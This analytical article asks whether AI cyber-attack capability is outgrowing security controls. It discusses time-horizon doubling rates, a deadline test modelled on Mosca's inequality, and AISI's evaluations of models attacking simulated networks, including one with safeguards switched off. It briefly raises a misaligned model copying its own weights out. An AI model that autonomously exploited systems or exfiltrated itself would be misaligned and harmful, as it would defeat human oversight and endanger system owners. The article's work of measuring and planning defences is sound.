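# Is AI advancing too fast for existing security controls? The case for faster security engineering and how to test it

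## The argument that AI is advancing faster than security

Security engineering means designing and building measures that protect computer systems, and the buildings and staff around them, from attack. Many governments, AI companies and security researchers argue that this work must now start earlier and go faster, because the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) grow in months while important protective measures take years to put in place. Their argument is about whether defences will be ready in time, not whether engineers know how to build them or how dangerous AI will prove to be.

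Scholars of law and technology call the general pattern the "pacing problem". *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays on how legislatures, regulators and courts fall behind new technologies. In the security version of the argument, the people who fall behind are those who have to design chips, build secure facilities or get thousands of firms to update their software.

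### Basic terms

A security control is any technical, physical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack or an unauthorised action, such as a firewall or a rule that two people must approve a sensitive operation. AI researchers also use "control" to mean keeping an AI system from acting on goals its makers did not intend. That is a different subject, but the two overlap, because a barrier that stops a spy from copying a model would also obstruct a model that tried to copy itself out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the non-profit SL5 Task Force, uses the security meaning. It builds on the US government's standard catalogue of security controls and leaves measures specific to misaligned AI for later versions.

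Attacks on ordinary software often begin with a vulnerability, a flaw in a program or its settings that an attacker can use. An exploit is a working method, usually code, for using the flaw in an attack. A patch changes the software to remove the flaw, but it protects only the machines on which it is installed.

One episode from October 2026 involved all three. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* recounts that two members of a defence consortium under OpenAI had independently found a vulnerability in PHP, a programming language used by tens of millions of web applications. The news broke on 21 October, before a patch was ready, and governments advised organisations to take affected systems offline in the meantime. Then someone accidentally released a video that demonstrated the flaw, and outsiders used AI tools to work out from it how to build an exploit. The details were public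 more than twelve hours before the patch was due.

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learns in training, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Developers of frontier models, the most capable at a given date, usually keep the weights private and sell access. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot withdraw it or monitor its use. An ability that first appears in a restricted frontier model may therefore appear later in models that nobody supervises.

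Researchers often track the growth of AI ability with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon at 80% reliability would complete four in five tasks that take an expert an hour, however quickly the model itself works. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimates time horizons for cyberattack skills. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes these estimates as inexact predictors, because models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and complete others that people find hard.

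A quantity with a doubling time of *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) over *L* months. As a hypothetical example, if a time horizon doubles every six months and a control takes three years to build, the horizon will be 2^6, or 64, times longer when the control starts working than when somebody decided to build it. The designers therefore have to plan for attackers they cannot yet observe, although the danger would not be 64 times greater, because task length does not measure harm.

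### Four premises and a conclusion

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. AI capability that helps attackers, or that makes AI systems worth stealing, grows in months.
2. Important security controls take years to build and put in place.
3. Nobody can add those controls at short notice.
4. The need for them will become plain only when it is too late to start.

Therefore defenders should start now and work faster.

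Premise 1 alone does not put defenders behind, because they can use the same models. In a 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, Sella Nevo argued that attackers can immediately use a new tool against existing flaws, while defenders often have to evaluate it, get approvals and coordinate before using it on a critical system. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave much the same explanation in September 2026. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports his view that the obstacle is mostly organisational politics, because a defender's automated tool can break the business it protects, which attackers don't have to worry about.

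Premise 2 could be true even if premise 3 is false. For example, a secure data centre might take four years on an ordinary schedule but only one year in an emergency with unlimited money. Waiting would then be much more reasonable. The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to switch on its highest level of protection within six months of choosing to, and hopes to do this by having them complete the slow parts (buildings, hardware, staff) beforehand. In effect, the Task Force accepts that premise 3 is true today and is trying to make it false.

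Premise 4 is harder to judge because it is about a warning that has not come yet. AISI's tests give some warning, though AISI concedes that they do not show when AI will reach a particular threshold. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, seems to think the warning has already arrived. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* previewed his speech of November 2026, in which he pressed organisations to act now or explain later "that we saw the warning signs, understood the risks" and still chose badly. If Horne is right, premise 4 is false for a lot of ordinary software, but this strengthens the conclusion, because once the need is clear, long construction times are reason enough to begin.

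The four premises support starting security work now better than they support doing it faster. Someone who starts early enough may not need to hurry, and hurried security work can introduce flaws. A critic could also accept all four premises and prefer to slow AI development or restrict who may use the strongest models.

### AI systems, and everything else

The argument covers two jobs that have little in common in practice. The first is securing AI systems themselves, which means protecting the weights, the research behind them, and the data and machines that produce them. Growth in capability matters here mainly because it makes these assets more valuable to attackers. A spy agency would want the weights of a model that could automate AI research even if the agency didn't use AI to steal them. Only a few companies hold frontier models, and the controls that are slow to put in place include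 shielded buildings, staff vetting and security features that chip makers must design years ahead. Nevo adds a commercial reason for delay. A company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, and it may fall behind its rivals if it spends heavily on security and they do not.

The other job is securing the rest of the world's software and infrastructure against attackers who use AI. Writing a patch may take hours, but getting it onto every affected machine takes longer because many separate owners have to act, and some machines can't be patched at all. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, an April 2026 article on Schneier on Security by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and a co-author, sorts systems by how easily they can be patched. They wrote it after the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can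 find vulnerabilities and write working exploits without expert guidance. They observe that phones, web browsers and major internet services are easy to patch, while industrial equipment and household devices may be hard or impossible to patch and need a restrictive firewall around them. Premise 2 is therefore doubtful for a browser but close to obvious for a networked electrical transformer.

Protecting AI models from theft and securing everybody else's software are related jobs. Thieves who had a frontier model's weights could use the model to attack other people's software, and AI companies also run on ordinary software, up to billions of lines of it according to Nevo. But evidence about one job does not settle questions about the other. For example, a record number of browser patches in one month does not show how long it takes to build a guarded data centre.

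### Who makes the argument

AISI supports premise 1 for ordinary software. In May 2026 it reported that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can complete on their own had been doubling in months rather than years, and it advised that "the time to invest in strong security baselines is now." The simulated company networks in its tests had no active defenders, and AISI says the results do not show how the models would perform against defended real-world systems. AISI also did not measure how long defences take to build, so its advice to act now rests partly on a judgement about defenders that it did not test.

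The SL5 Task Force is the fullest source for premises 2 and 3. It is named after Security Level 5, the top of a scale from the research organisation RAND. Protection at that level could plausibly withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues devoted their first draft to the requirements that organisations must plan years ahead, because such capabilities "cannot be retrofitted on short notice when the need becomes urgent". Security staff at several AI companies and former government specialists helped them, so the claim is informed. However, the task force exists to promote SL5, and the claim concerns the most demanding level of protection, which most systems will never need.

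Nevo makes nearly the whole argument, but only about the security of AI systems. If American security depended tomorrow on protecting these systems from hostile states, he wrote, "we'd still be years away from being able to do so". He asked for a two-to-three-year government programme to develop tools that could raise security quickly if needed, even if nobody deployed all of them at once. He expects that the programme would not in itself slow AI progress, which makes the proposal easier to accept for people who doubt the danger.

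Comparing AISI's doubling times with the Task Force's construction schedules is not a reliable way to measure the gap between AI capabilities and security. AISI tested attacks on small, undefended networks, while SL5 is meant to defend against states that already employ very skilled people. AI may well bring weaker attackers up to a level that threatens AI companies, as Nevo expects, but the size of that effect is a separate question.

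Governments have also made this argument about software in general. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The summary of NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

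### What the dissenters dispute

In *AI Has Changed Attack Speed, Not Security Fundamentals*, published in the trade publication SecurityWeek, Joshua Goldfarb (2026) accepts that AI speeds up the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities but denies that this calls for a new kind of security. Even "virtual patching", which blocks attacks on a flaw before the flaw is fixed, is in his view still a matter of layered defences and sound application security. Casey Ellis (2026), founder of Bugcrowd, a company that organises outside hackers to look for flaws, similarly expects no change in the fundamentals in *Dichotomies*, "only an increase in the tempo and the urgency of them". He points out that attackers also use misplaced passwords, bad settings and excessive trust between systems, which are more common than the much-discussed memory bugs and harder to fix at scale.

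If they are right, much of the money should go to work that security teams already know how to do and have put off. Horne agrees on this point. He blames vulnerabilities that organisations have tolerated for too long, and says AI has not invented new ways to attack. Premises 1 and 2, however, are about speed. Even Ellis, who has little patience for alarm, believes that AI could rewrite a lot of today's deployed software within 18 months and that nobody could practically put the results into use in that time, which amounts to premise 2. The argument about fundamentals is also weaker for AI systems at the SL5 level, where Thiergart and colleagues want security features that current AI chips lack.

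Schneier objects to the evidence for premise 1. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public, citing its capacity for cyberattack, and had set up Project Glasswing so that selected companies could use the model to find and fix software flaws. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that many press outlets had "uncritically parroted Anthropic’s claims", and he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He found Anthropic's progress report fishy because it listed many discoveries but almost no patches, and the company would not release the details that might have explained the difference. His complaint is fair, because a developer gains from a reputation for alarming power, and a claim that only the developer can check deserves less trust.

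It is less clear how much to discount the companies' claims. Two months earlier, Schneier's *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* had cited the security company Aisle, which reproduced Anthropic's findings with older, cheaper, public models. Reproducing a known flaw may be easier than finding it, but if Aisle's result holds generally, the capability is more widespread than Anthropic implied, which is hardly reassuring. In the same post, Schneier wrote that everyone who was panicking was "correct about the problem". In November, *AI Vulnerability Finding* (Schneier, 2026) responded to a startling but disputable count of newly found bugs with "It is a new world out there." Schneier disputes companies' claims about particular models, but he accepts that AI is getting better at finding vulnerabilities. Premise 1 also has some support besides Anthropic's word, because AISI tested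 Mythos Preview on its own tasks.

Other sceptics accept that AI is advancing quickly but doubt that this favours attackers. The Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* credits defenders with at least a temporary advantage, because many of the flaws now coming to light are years old, fixing them makes everyone safer, and there is little sign of widespread success among criminals who use AI. Martin noted in September 2026 that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, with no comparable rise in attacks. Schneier suggested in April that defenders benefit because finding a flaw in order to fix it is easier for an AI than both finding and exploiting it. Chismon still expects attackers to gain the advantage, because defenders cannot automate their work as freely. Schneier thinks the defenders' advantage will probably shrink as stronger models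 reach the public. The editorial calls the present a "crucial window" for hardening defences, and AISI wrote of a "critical window" in May, but none of them says how long it will last.

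## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

The claim that "AI is moving too fast for our controls" is too vague to test. A testable version has to include a specific AI capability, control, attacker and date.

Here is a hypothetical claim about ordinary software: by the end of 2028, criminals using open-weight models, which anyone can download, will be able to break into a typical regional hospital's network without expert help, and the hospital will not have finished dividing that network into separately guarded parts. The capability is breaking in without expert help, and the control is dividing the network. The date depends on the attacker. A foreign intelligence service already employs people who can break in, so AI may hardly matter to it, while criminals who depend on open-weight models have to wait until those models are capable enough. Without a date, whoever makes the claim can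 always reply that the attack hasn't come yet.

When the aim is to protect an AI model, the relevant capability is that of the model spies would steal. The threshold might be the point at which a model can do enough AI research on its own to justify a state's best operation to steal it. The control might then be a shielded data centre. Some people who make the argument switch between this capability and AI's skill at hacking, citing the hacking skill as proof that model weights have become more valuable. Nobody can test their claim until they choose one of the two capabilities.

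### Fast change and a widening gap

Comparing how often new models appear with how long a control takes to build is not enough to show that protection is falling behind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains why for catastrophic risk from AI, and the same reasoning applies to computer security. The paper defines τ_AI as the typical interval between important capability changes coming into use, and τ_response as the time people need to assess those changes and put an adequate response in place. If τ_AI is shorter than τ_response, change arrives faster than people can respond to it. Whether protection falls behind also depends on the size of each change, on the safety margin (the amount by which existing controls exceed what present threats require), and on whether existing controls already cover the new behaviour.

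Suppose one could score capability and protection in the same points. A company starts using a stronger model every three months, and each model adds two points to what an attacker could do with it. The company takes a year to respond, and each response adds ten points of protection. New models arrive four times as often as responses, yet the gap narrows because protection grows by ten points a year and capability by only eight. If each model added three points instead, capability would grow by twelve points a year and the gap would widen, even though the timing was the same.

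Whether the delay does harm depends on the safety margin. In the two-point case, new models reduce the margin by six points in the nine months before the first response is ready. A company that began with a ten-point margin stays protected throughout, but one that began with three points is exposed from the sixth month until the response arrives, even though its gap is narrowing from year to year.

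Sometimes a new capability needs no response. If a firewall blocks every outside connection to a factory controller, it blocks new exploits sent from outside as well as old ones, however quickly an AI model can write them. Sienicki and Sienicki add that an organisation can postpone a deployment until the safeguards are ready. An AI company can do this with its own model, but most owners of ordinary software, such as hospitals, can't postpone attackers' use of somebody else's.

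The gap between AI capability and security control widens only if capability grows faster than control when both are measured on the same scale. Sienicki and Sienicki write the gap as G = C_AI − C_control and note that this condition follows from the notation and is not evidence that capability is outpacing control. They also distinguish whether the gap is growing from whether the controls are adequate. A widening gap can stay within an acceptable margin for years, and controls can be inadequate from the start even if the gap stays constant.

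Sienicki and Sienicki think attack and defence have no common scale, at least in general, since neither quantity "has an agreed scalar measure". RAND's Security Levels come fairly close, because they grade a company's protection by the attackers it can withstand. But the levels are only ranked. Nobody knows whether the step from SL2 to SL3 is as large as the step from SL4 to SL5, so the levels can show that an attacker has outgrown a control but not how fast the gap between them is widening. For a single attack and a single control, researchers could build a scale by running each new model against the same defended system and recording how often it gets through. AISI's tests used undefended networks, so they measure only the attacking side. Until somebody tests models against defended systems in this way, the claim that "the gap is widening" will have little measurable meaning.

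### The timing test

Comparing dates instead of scoring capability and control avoids much of this difficulty. One can ask when the capability will reach the level at which the control becomes necessary, and whether the control will be working by then.

Suppose a time horizon now stands at *h₀* and doubles every *d* months. Setting its length after *t* months, *h₀* × 2^(*t*/*d*), equal to a threshold *h∗* and solving for *t* gives the time to the threshold:

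T = d × log₂(h∗/h₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left, and multiplying it by *d* converts it to months. The control is late if its lead time, measured from the decision to build it until it works where it is needed, exceeds *T*.

In a hypothetical case, the present horizon is one hour, the threshold is 16 hours and the control takes 24 months to build. The horizon must double four times to reach the threshold. If it doubles every eight months, AISI's earlier estimate for cyber tasks, *T* is 32 months and the control is ready eight months early. At AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months, *T* is 18.8 months and the control is 5.2 months late. The break-even doubling time is 24 ÷ 4, or six months, so two people who disagree about this control need only settle whether the doubling time is shorter or longer than that.

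Changing one assumption at a time shows how firm the verdict is:

| Assumption, with a 24-month control | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon 1 hour, threshold 16 hours | 8 months to spare | 5.2 months late |
| Threshold 64 hours | 24 months to spare | 4.2 months to spare |
| Threshold 4 hours | 8 months late | 14.6 months late |
| Horizon already 2 hours | exactly on time | 9.9 months late |
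| Attacker waits 6 more months for an open-weight model | 14 months to spare | 0.8 months to spare |

A fourfold error in the threshold shifts the estimated date by only two doubling times, which helps because nobody knows thresholds precisely. The last row shows why the claim should specify the attacker. At the faster doubling time, the same control is late against an attacker with access to the best restricted model but just in time against one who has to wait for a free model.

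A late control may still be worth building, but its designers have to plan for a horizon longer than the threshold. At the faster doubling time, the horizon would be about 34 hours when the control started working, more than twice the threshold. Each month of delay also uses up a month of spare time, so if the hypothetical organisation spends eight months deciding whether to begin, it has none left in the slower case.

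The threshold is only a proxy for a level of risk. Someone might choose sixteen hours because they estimate that a certain kind of break-in takes a skilled intruder two working days of hands-on work, but AISI itself calls time horizons inexact predictors. The success rate matters too. An attacker who can try a hundred times unnoticed could do well with a model that works one time in ten, but an attacker who would be exposed by the first failed attempt needs a far more reliable one. Choosing *h∗* therefore raises the problem of the common scale again, because it requires judging how much capability the present controls can withstand. The formula is useful mainly because anyone using it has to state that judgement as a number, which others can then dispute.

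It also assumes that the horizon will keep doubling at a steady rate. This is a moderate assumption for a control that takes two years, but a very strong one for a control that takes ten.

### Mosca's inequality

The best-known test of this form comes from cryptography. Large enough quantum computers will do certain calculations fast enough to break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic. Mosca (2015) argued in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* that organisations must move to quantum-resistant methods before such machines exist, and even earlier if their information has to stay secret for a long time. He thought suitable methods were available but that the move would be "neither easy nor fast".

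Mosca (2017), in *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk*, argued that there is reason to worry if *X* + *Y* > *Z*. *X* is the number of years the information must stay secret, *Y* is the number of years the migration takes, and *Z* is the number of years until somebody can break the current encryption.

The reason for adding *X* is that an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them later. Suppose a health service must keep records secret for ten years, needs five years to migrate, and has twelve years before quantum computers arrive. It finishes migrating seven years early, so its systems keep working. But records it sends under the old encryption in year five must stay secret until year fifteen, and anyone who intercepted them can read them from year twelve. Everything the service sends between years two and five can be read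 before its ten years of secrecy are up.

Dropping *X* from Mosca's inequality gives the timing test above, with *Y* as the lead time and *Z* as *T*. In his slides, Mosca describes a collapse "with no quick fix" if *Y* alone exceeds *Z*. He also warns that rushing the migration would be expensive and disruptive and would lead to vulnerable implementations.

For a control that stops live attacks, such as a patch, *X* is zero and the simpler test is enough. *X* matters when an attacker can take something now and use it later. For example, a thief could copy a company's private source code today and search it for vulnerabilities with a better model in three years. Equipment that nobody can patch is similar, except that *X* measures years of service instead of years of secrecy. If a factory installs a controller the day before a safer design becomes available and keeps it for fifteen years, the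 old design has to withstand attacks for fifteen more years.

The comparison with quantum computing makes the AI case look stronger than it is in one respect. For quantum computing, *Z* is uncertain but refers to a fairly definite event, the arrival of a machine that can break a particular kind of key. AI ability improves gradually and unevenly across many tasks, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a given threshold matters at all.

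### What the usual evidence can show

People often support the general claim with surveys that could not establish it. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that there is clear evidence of a "widening gap" between the adoption of AI and its security. Their first two figures come from the World Economic Forum's 2025 report, in which 66% of organisations expected AI to have the most significant impact on cybersecurity in the coming year, but only 37% had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them.

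Showing that a gap is widening takes at least two surveys, because one survey measures only its level at a single time. These two percentages also measure different things, since one is an expectation and the other a practice. A firm could belong to the 66% because it expected AI to improve its defences.

There is a second measurement, and it points the other way. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, published in January 2026, about six months before *AI Security Priorities*, reports that the share of organisations with a process for assessing their AI tools rose from 37% to 64% in a year. Of the organisations surveyed, 40% reviewed their tools periodically and 24% assessed them only once, which leaves roughly a third with no process.

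The rise is weaker evidence than it looks. Axios' *AI seen as biggest cyber disruptor of 2025* (2025) reports 321 participants in the earlier survey, while AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* (2026) reports 804 respondents from 92 countries in the later one. If both samples had been random, chance could explain a difference of only about six percentage points, but they probably were not, so a change in who answered could explain part of the 27-point rise. Having a process does not mean that it works. Organisations may also have adopted AI tools faster than they learned to check them, in which case the number of unchecked tools could have grown while the share of organisations with a process nearly doubled.

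The difference between the expectation and practice figures was 29 points in 2025 and 30 points in 2026, when 94% of respondents called AI the most significant driver of change in cybersecurity. That one-point change would not show a trend even if it made sense to subtract one figure from the other.

The recommendations Gekker and colleagues make do not depend on the two percentages. They asked experts to score possible priorities for importance and difficulty, and a control can be worth building whether or not the gap is growing. They disclose that some of them work for companies that sell services the paper recommends, and RAND arranged an independent review with that conflict in mind. The experts also reported that foreign states are targeting American AI. This is relevant to whether a threat exists, but it doesn't give a rate of growth either.

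A second kind of figure comes only from organisations that have had an incident. IBM (2025) reported that 97% of organisations with a breach of their AI models or applications lacked proper AI access controls, which limit who and what may use a system. The Ponemon Institute studied 600 organisations for IBM, all of which had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Only 13% reported a breach involving AI, so the 97% is a share of about 78 organisations. The figure also has no comparison group. If 97% of organisations without an AI breach also lacked these controls, the data would show no benefit from having them.

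A year later, IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) supplied part of what was missing. Among 602 breached organisations, about one in five reported an AI-related breach, and 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls. Across the study, only 40% of organisations used access controls on AI models and data. If the two questions measured the same thing, this implies that about 48% of the organisations without an AI-related breach had such controls, compared with 8% of those with one. This large difference suggests that access controls help. Some of it may be hindsight, since a firm is more likely to call its controls improper after an attacker has got past them. The sample still contains no firm that avoided a breach altogether.

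Even a perfect comparison of this sort would not show that AI is moving too fast. Access controls are an old idea, and a firm that has none on its AI systems may simply have neglected them. Missing controls fit Goldfarb and Ellis's view that most of the work is familiar and overdue at least as well as they fit the claim that AI is moving too fast.

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, is more careful with IBM's 97%. He takes it as a sign that companies' controls have not kept pace with AI, along with a finding by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, that 74% of organisations give AI agents more privileges than necessary. But he concedes that the surveys "do not directly identify" the link his argument needs between how capable an AI system is and how much authority a firm gives it, so he assumes the link and works out what would follow. In his model, better AI earns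 a firm more but does more damage if an attacker takes it over, because the firm has given it wider access. Where breaches are expensive enough, an improvement in AI can lead a sensible firm to use less of it. Firms would then slow down on their own, which simple comparisons of speed leave out. The effect disappears if the firm can restrict each system to the data and powers its task requires.

This result is theoretical, but researchers could test its main assumption. They would need to record what each new generation of AI systems is allowed to read, change and approve inside the same firms, and check whether those permissions grow as the models improve.

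Repeated measurements of one quantity are better evidence of a trend. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) gives the average time organisations took to identify and contain a breach in each year from 2017. It peaked at 287 days in 2021 and fell to 241 by 2025. Defenders were getting faster on this measure, which counts against a general claim that they were falling behind. However, the data stop in February 2025, before the models that prompted most of the present alarm were released, and an average over all breaches cannot show whether a particular control will be ready in time.

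For a claim that names its capability, control, attacker and date, these findings would count for or against it:

| Question | Would support the claim | Would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be capable of the attack by the date? | Successive models succeed more often at the named attack, against active defenders | Models improve on practice tasks but still fail once defenders respond |
| Will this attacker have it? | Models the attacker can obtain reach the threshold before the date | The ability stays in restricted models until after the date |
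| Will the control be late? | Lead times of similar finished projects exceed *T* at every plausible doubling time | The lead time is shorter than *T*, or a simpler measure can cover the interval |
| Is there a safety margin? | Present controls barely stop today's models | Present controls stop models well beyond those the attacker has |
| Do existing controls cover the new ability? | New models get past controls that stopped older ones | New models find more flaws, but existing barriers still block the attack |
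| Is the gap widening? | The same organisations, asked the same question at several dates, have more and more unprotected systems | The number of unprotected systems falls or stays level |
| Does lacking the control matter? | Firms without it suffer more incidents than similar firms with it | Both groups suffer incidents at about the same rate |
| Is speed the cause? | Firms that began as soon as they saw the need still finished too late | Firms had known of the control for years and had not begun |

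## Measuring how fast attackers' AI capability is growing

To use the timing test, one has to know how capable attackers' models are now and how fast they are improving. Estimating this takes five steps:

1. Choose the capability that the control has to withstand.
2. Find a measurement of that capability that somebody has repeated on successive models.
3. Check whether the newest models have reached the top of the test.
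4. Compare the test conditions with the real target.
5. Add the diffusion lag, the time between a capability first appearing in a restricted frontier model and its becoming widely available.

The last step applies only to attackers who can't get hold of the restricted model.

### Choosing a capability and a measurement

Attack skills improve at different rates, so the measured growth in attackers' capability can depend on which skill is tested. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, compares the model OpenAI launched in September 2026 with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%, while success at evading detection barely changed, from 51% to 52%. The first result is more relevant to an organisation deciding how fast it must patch, and the second to one deciding whether it can rely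 on a team that watches for intruders.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are also separate skills. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, concludes that Claude Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits for known flaws but perhaps not in finding new ones. Companies with access to Mythos reported far more vulnerabilities after its release, but Anthropic had also offered them up to $100 million in credits, so they may just have searched more. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

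It helps to measure a quantity that can keep growing. AISI at first reported mainly success rates. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from 9% in late 2023 to 50% about two years later. This is clearly fast progress, but a success rate cannot exceed 100%, and these two figures do not show when models will manage tasks ten times longer. Time horizons are better suited to that question.

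### AISI's cyber time horizons

AISI's post of May 2026 is a good worked example because AISI gave most of the reasons for doubting its own estimate. Each task in its "narrow" suite is a self-contained exercise, such as breaking into a web application or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI assigned each task the time a cyber expert would need, timing people on over a third of the tasks and using experts' estimates for the rest. A model's horizon is the task length at which it is estimated to succeed 80% of the time, using at most 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

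AISI fitted an exponential curve to the results of the most capable models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which is 2.8-fold growth per year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth per year, for the period since late 2024, when "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering came into use. Such a large revision within three months is a reason to treat both figures as provisional.

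AISI left out one model at a time to check whether a single model was responsible for the trend. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The hypothetical 24-month control discussed earlier breaks even at a doubling time of six months, so it would be late at any value in that range.

Errors in the tasks affect all models, so leaving out some models does not protect against them. An error that doubled every task's time rating would not change the growth rate, but an error confined to the long tasks would. Suppose horizons rose from 15 minutes to eight hours in 23.5 months, which is five doublings of 4.7 months each. If the tasks rated at eight hours actually take an expert four hours, there were only four doublings, and the doubling time is 5.9 months. AISI has the least evidence about the long tasks, because only six take eight hours or more and it timed few people on them.

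A separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used 291 tasks and ten security professionals and found a slightly slower rate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the study's doubling times, measured at 50% success, as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. At 5.7 months, the hypothetical control would be only about a month late. Together, the two studies suggest that the recent doubling time is between four and six months, which is precise enough to show that a five-year project would be too slow but not to decide close cases.

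### When models reach the top of the test

The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six of the long tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token cap. Results like these show that a model has a long horizon but do not establish its length. Both models were well above the 4.7-month trend, but AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of faster growth. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

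A test that has reached its ceiling also makes strong models look alike. GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several cyber tests, which led some people to doubt that Mythos Preview was special. Epoch AI points out that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos, and many used tests on which both models were near the maximum. Epoch combined about fifteen tests, including newer and harder ones, into a single cyber index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). One of the harder tests was ExploitBench, in which models try to write exploits for 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. By September, OpenAI was reporting a score of 100% on it for GPT-6 Astra.

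AISI's other approach is to have models attack simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes "Cooling Tower", the other range, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 at first completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed Cooling Tower. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The improvement came from a later version of the same model, so a test result applies only to the version tested. Ten attempts are also too few for a precise estimate, since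 six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December 2026 AISI announced that two had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol did not succeed in any of its runs.

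GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time. This is strong evidence that capability rose a great deal between the two models, but it doesn't give a doubling time, because the results don't show how far Sol was below the threshold or how far Astra is above it. AISI's newest test was at its ceiling the first time AISI used it.

### How test conditions differ from real targets

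Some features of AISI's tests make models look more dangerous than they would be in a real attack, and others make them look less so:

| Condition of the test | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders | Overstates capability |
| The model starts with access to the network | Overstates it, unless the attacker already has a way in |
| The builders of The Last Ones planted a route for the attack | Overstates it |
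| Setting off an alert carries no penalty | Overstates it |
| Zero Energy's testers switched off the models' safeguards | Overstates it for users of the public version, but not for someone who has stolen the weights |
| Narrow tasks have a cap of 2.5 million tokens | Understates it |
| Narrow tasks use a simple scaffold, the software through which a model runs commands | Understates it |
| No person helps the model | Understates what a skilled attacker could do with it |
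| Expert times are often estimates, and few tasks are long | Could do either |

The token cap probably distorts both the measured level of capability and its growth rate, whereas a flaw that affected every model equally would distort only the level. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. At Lyptus's doubling time, that difference equals about ten months of progress. AISI found that recent models gain more than older ones from extra tokens, so a fixed cap also hides some of the growth.

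The missing defences matter more to most defenders than the cap, and Zero Energy was partly an attempt to add them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the network had stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted attack route. The controls included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and automated protection on individual machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The models had no passwords, only the objective of gaining administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

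The network was still easier to attack than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the externally facing machines. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and nobody was watching for the intrusion. A real security team would have had about 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra's typical attack, but AISI did not test whether one would.

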